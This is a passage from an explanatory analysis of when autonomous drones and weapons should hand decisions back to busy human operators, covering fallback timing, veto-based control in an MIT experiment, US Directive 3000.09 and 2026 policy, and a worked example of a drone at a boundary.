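Automated cars have a similar fallback. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer themselves along motorway lanes. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on. Unless the car has a severe fault, this begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If the car knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never answers. The regulation thus adds the length of the fallback to the notice:

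**latest request time = moment of need − time allowed for an answer − duration of the fallback**

The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 7 seconds to stop and has to ask the driver to take over at least 17 seconds ahead. A drone designer can make the same calculation with the time the aircraft takes to turn round, and should use the earlier of this result and the latest safe request time. The comparison goes no further because a car stopped in a motorway lane, though in danger, is not at risk of enemy attack.

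### Passing the request to another person

Another operator can answer the request if they are qualified on the system, authorized to decide and free. This saves time only if they have been following the aircraft from the start, because otherwise they would need as long as the first operator to understand the situation.

A backup operator may be busy for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of two operators has a 60% chance of answering in time. If their chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will answer in time. If the same attack occupies both, the figure could be close to 60%, about the same as with one operator. A backup in another unit or at a distant headquarters is less likely to be caught up in the same attack, but reaching them depends on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

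Asking both people at once is faster than waiting for the first to time out, but they may give different answers, or each may assume the other has taken control. The system should give control to one named person, show both who it is, and keep the fallback running until that person confirms.

Operators in the MIT simulation could ask a higher authority to postpone a target's deadline, but they had little chance of approval unless they asked several minutes ahead. They often kept asking until the last instant, neglecting their other aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues think the operators overestimated their small chance of success. A system that passes requests to headquarters should therefore show the operator when it is too late to expect a reply.

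### Using an answer approved before the mission

An operator or commander can approve an answer in advance, while calm, so that getting it takes no time when it is needed. The approval has to come with conditions, as the early question to aircraft 2's operator did, and the machine must be able to check them. Software can check that it has tracked the same vehicle without a break, or that it is less than a kilometre past a line, but it is much less able to check that the vehicle is "behaving suspiciously".

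This option is weakest when a sensor failure triggers the request. The machine then cannot check whether the conditions for the approval still hold, so it should treat the approval as void and use its fallback. Designers should also expect planners to approve too much. A planner who imagines the usual case can easily sign an entry that also covers an unusual one, and nobody will review the entry when it takes effect.

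### Interrupting the engagement

The system can also interrupt the protected period and let the operator choose between the two tasks. That makes sense if the operator would stop firing on hearing the message, which was the test for exceptions to a protected period. A warning that a drone is about to crash into a friendly position meets that test, but a warning that an unarmed drone is near its boundary rarely does.

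The harm from an interruption depends on the stage of the engagement. Before launch, the operator can usually stop and may lose only the chance to hit the target. After launch, a missile that guides itself needs little further attention, so the operator may be free before the protected period ends. An operator who has to guide the missile cannot leave without risking that it lands somewhere else. Designers can divide the protected period by stage and type of guidance, and let urgent requests through only when the operator can safely leave.

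Breaking off a defence against an incoming attack may get people killed, including the operator. Even when stopping is safe, it may not leave enough time for the handback. If aircraft 2's operator stopped all other work at 80 seconds, 45 seconds would remain for a handback that takes 60.

### Acting unless someone objects

Under action unless vetoed, the system announces what it is going to do and does it unless the operator cancels in time. Whether this is better than waiting for approval depends partly on whether a wrong action is worse than a missed one, and partly on the length of the veto window. If the window is too short for the operator to understand the announcement and respond, the system is in effect acting alone. In the invented trial from earlier, 5% of operators with nothing else to do took longer than 30 seconds to respond.

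The MIT experiment tested a veto of this kind. Its participants were ten men and two women aged 20 to 42, nine of them air force officers or reserve officer trainees. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute missions with 19 targets. The orders changed 7 times in one mission and 13 times in the other. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- **Table:** a list of targets and times, with the operator arming and firing every weapon.
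- **Timeline:** the same information as a coloured chart.
- **Timeline with advice:** the chart also highlighted coming busy periods and suggested which deadlines to postpone.
- **Veto:** the software armed and fired by itself when the rules allowed it, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to cancel.

The p-value in the table below is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the four versions were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

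| Measure | Best version | Worst version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | Veto | Timeline with advice | 0.076 |
| Total time that aircraft spent waiting | Veto | Timeline with advice | 0.018 |
| Speed of answering questions from commanders | Timeline | Table | 0.002 |
| Shots at targets withdrawn from the orders | Timeline, with or without advice | Table, then veto | 0.878 |

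The veto version shortened waits and probably improved scores, although the improvement in scores was statistically significant only when compared with the timeline with advice, and only in the busier mission. Its users answered commanders' questions no faster than people who fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of what the software was doing itself took effort.

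The study recorded only eight shots at targets that a message had already withdrawn from the orders, and the number did not differ significantly between versions. People using the table, who pressed every button themselves, fired the most of these shots. The study's summary is therefore misleading when it states that the veto version led to more cases of an aircraft destroying a "friendly target". The experiment gives little reason to think that a veto causes more wrong shots than manual firing, but with three people per version it could easily have missed such an effect.

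Workload made a clearer difference. Operators fired on seven withdrawn targets in the busier mission and one in the calmer mission (p = 0.034). The busier mission nominally gave each person three opportunities for the mistake rather than two, but that explains only a small part of the gap. An operator who approves every shot can still approve a wrong one at a workload peak, which is a reason to control the timing of requests in either arrangement.

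With the veto version, operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times, but used the cancel button for only five of them. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a sign that these operators understood the situation. It also suggests that the final countdown mattered less than the earlier message about the change of orders. A designer who relies on a veto should therefore send the operator any news that could change the decision as soon as it arrives, rather than wait for the countdown.

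The timeline with advice produced poor results. Operators who could see future busy periods tried to rearrange the whole schedule and neglected what was about to happen. Workload forecasts may therefore be more useful to the software that times the requests than to the operators who receive them.

### The American rule on unfinished engagements

US policy rules out some of these options for weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon system that cannot finish within its intended limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

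In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required such a system to "seek" input, which a lenient reader could have taken to mean that the system only had to ask. The later wording, "obtain", removes that reading. A weapon that has reached its limits may not treat an unanswered request as consent, although a supervised weapon within its limits may still act unless vetoed. An answer approved before the mission probably does not count as "additional" input. A commander who wants the weapon to be able to go further has to set wider limits at the start.

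This rule makes requests most likely during an engagement, when it becomes clear that the weapon cannot finish in time or within the area. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the 2012 text limited only the duration of an engagement, while the latest version also limits its geographic area and allows for other limits. Each limit protects people the commander did not mean to put at risk, but it also creates another reason for the weapon to stop and send a request to a busy operator.

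Designers can make many of these requests happen earlier. Before launch, software can estimate whether the weapon is likely to finish within its limits and ask the operator for more time if the margin is small. Once in the air, the weapon also has to leave time to stop. If it has a ten-minute limit, its operator needs 60 seconds' notice and ending the engagement safely takes another 60, it should ask for more time by the end of the eighth minute. If no answer has come by the end of the ninth, it still has a minute to stop.

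The requirement to stop or get an answer applies even to supervised defences against sudden attacks, although these are exempt from senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but that waiver does not mention the requirement. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms such as aircraft 2, so the unit's own orders and airspace rules determine what that aircraft may do at its boundary.

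### The rules in 2026

The 2023 directive was probably still in force in early December 2026. It is valid for up to ten years (Human Rights Watch, 2023), so it should not lapse before 2033. In June, the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but no replacement was public three months after that deadline. The White House memorandum cancels an earlier one on AI in national security but leaves the directive in place until the Pentagon replaces it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some current rules may be secret.

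The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed, but it sets no time limit for that action. A commander who switches the software off the morning after a mistaken strike has taken corrective action, but too late to protect the people it hit. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter because operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

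Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the requirement for human judgement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The update could also extend the directive to more software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the rule on unfinished engagements might apply to a headquarters' targeting software as well as to the drone, and requests would reach staff officers as well as operators.

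The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, goes into more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people can supervise autonomous weapons and can intervene in or end an engagement. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and would have to give controllers adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would keep a record of failures and near misses. These provisions are not binding unless Congress passes them.

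The requirement for manual control is safer if read to mean that the weapon must first stop by itself and then let a person take over. If a fail-safe simply returns the weapon to its operator, it forces a handback, which will tend to happen at a workload peak because that is when systems fail. Researchers have little data on how often requests coincide with engagements in the field. The record of near misses could help fill that gap, but each entry would need to include what the operator was doing when the request came.

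### Whether to start an engagement that may need help

One view is that a system that may need human help during an engagement should not begin it. The people who would help are likely to be busy, and stopping halfway may be worse than never starting, because the enemy would then know about the attack and an armed weapon would still be in the air. On this view, the designer should prove before launch that the system can, at every stage, either finish alone or stop safely.

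The opposing view is that pausing in the face of fast missiles leads to deaths. A ship or base under attack cannot choose whether the engagement begins, and a defence that might need help is better than none. In 2003, crews who had to get permission for each Patriot shot often could not have got it in time to stop a ballistic missile. The directive also rejects extreme caution, stating in its definition of failure that reducing the risk of unintended engagements does not mean "never engaging targets".

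Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different engagements. Let *p* be the chance that the system needs help and has to stop partway, *B* the benefit of a completed engagement, and *H* the extra harm of stopping partway compared with never starting. Starting is worthwhile if:

**p < B / (B + H)**

| Engagement (invented values) | B | H | Start if the chance of having to stop is below |
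|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against an incoming missile | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Planned strike on a parked vehicle | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Defending a ship is worth trying even with an unreliable system, because a failed defence leaves the ship little worse off than no defence. A planned strike can be postponed to a better time, so waiting is better unless the system is fairly sure to complete it.

The formula assumes that a system stops when it needs help. The harder case is a defensive system that is unsure what it is shooting at and has no time to ask. If it fires anyway, it may hit a friendly aircraft. In both Patriot shootdowns, the missile that seemed to leave no time for a pause did not exist. The need for speed therefore supports firing without a fresh answer when the target is clearly a missile and the engagement is within its limits, but it is a much weaker reason when the system is asking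 because it is unsure of the target's identity. For those cases, the designer can look for reversible actions to take while the crew checks, such as launching decoys or moving the ship.

### Aircraft 2 at the boundary

Aircraft 2 will reach its boundary at 125 seconds and cannot circle there. The operator is firing until 130 seconds, and nobody else in the unit has been watching the aircraft. Asking anyone at 80 seconds would leave 45 seconds for a handback that needs 60. The aircraft must therefore either break off, turning back at the boundary and letting the vehicle go, or use an answer that headquarters approved before the mission.

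Suppose headquarters approved an entry in the unit's working agreement that lets aircraft 2 follow a vehicle across the boundary for up to 75 seconds if it has tracked the same vehicle without a break and no friendly aircraft is in the area beyond. Otherwise aircraft 2 turns back. In the earlier calculation, turning back was right in 60 cases out of 100 and following was right in the other 40. The table shows how many decisions each option gets right.

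| Option (all numbers invented) | Right when it should follow (of 40) | Right when it should turn back (of 60) | Total right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break off | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Approved answer, conditions checked reliably | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Approved answer, conditions checked with a poor camera | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The approved answer is right more often than breaking off, but it can also send the aircraft across the boundary when it should have turned back, which breaking off never does. With reliable checks, the approved answer leads to 24 more correct decisions and 6 wrong crossings per 100 cases, so it is better unless a wrong crossing does more than four times as much harm as a correct decision does good. With a poor camera, it leads to only 10 more correct decisions and 20 wrong crossings, so it is worse if a wrong crossing does more than half as much harm as a correct decision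 does good.

The choice then depends on what the boundary is. If it only separates two friendly units' areas, a wrong crossing may lead to an awkward radio call, and the approved answer is the better plan. If it is an international border, a wrong crossing could start a diplomatic crisis, and the aircraft should break off.

The approved answer also gives the operator time to take control. The aircraft can follow the vehicle from 125 to 200 seconds, so a request at 130 seconds leaves 70 seconds for a handback that takes 60. If nobody is in control by 200 seconds, the aircraft turns back. If it instead breaks off at the boundary, the operator needs only a short message after the engagement saying that aircraft 2 lost the vehicle and is returning.
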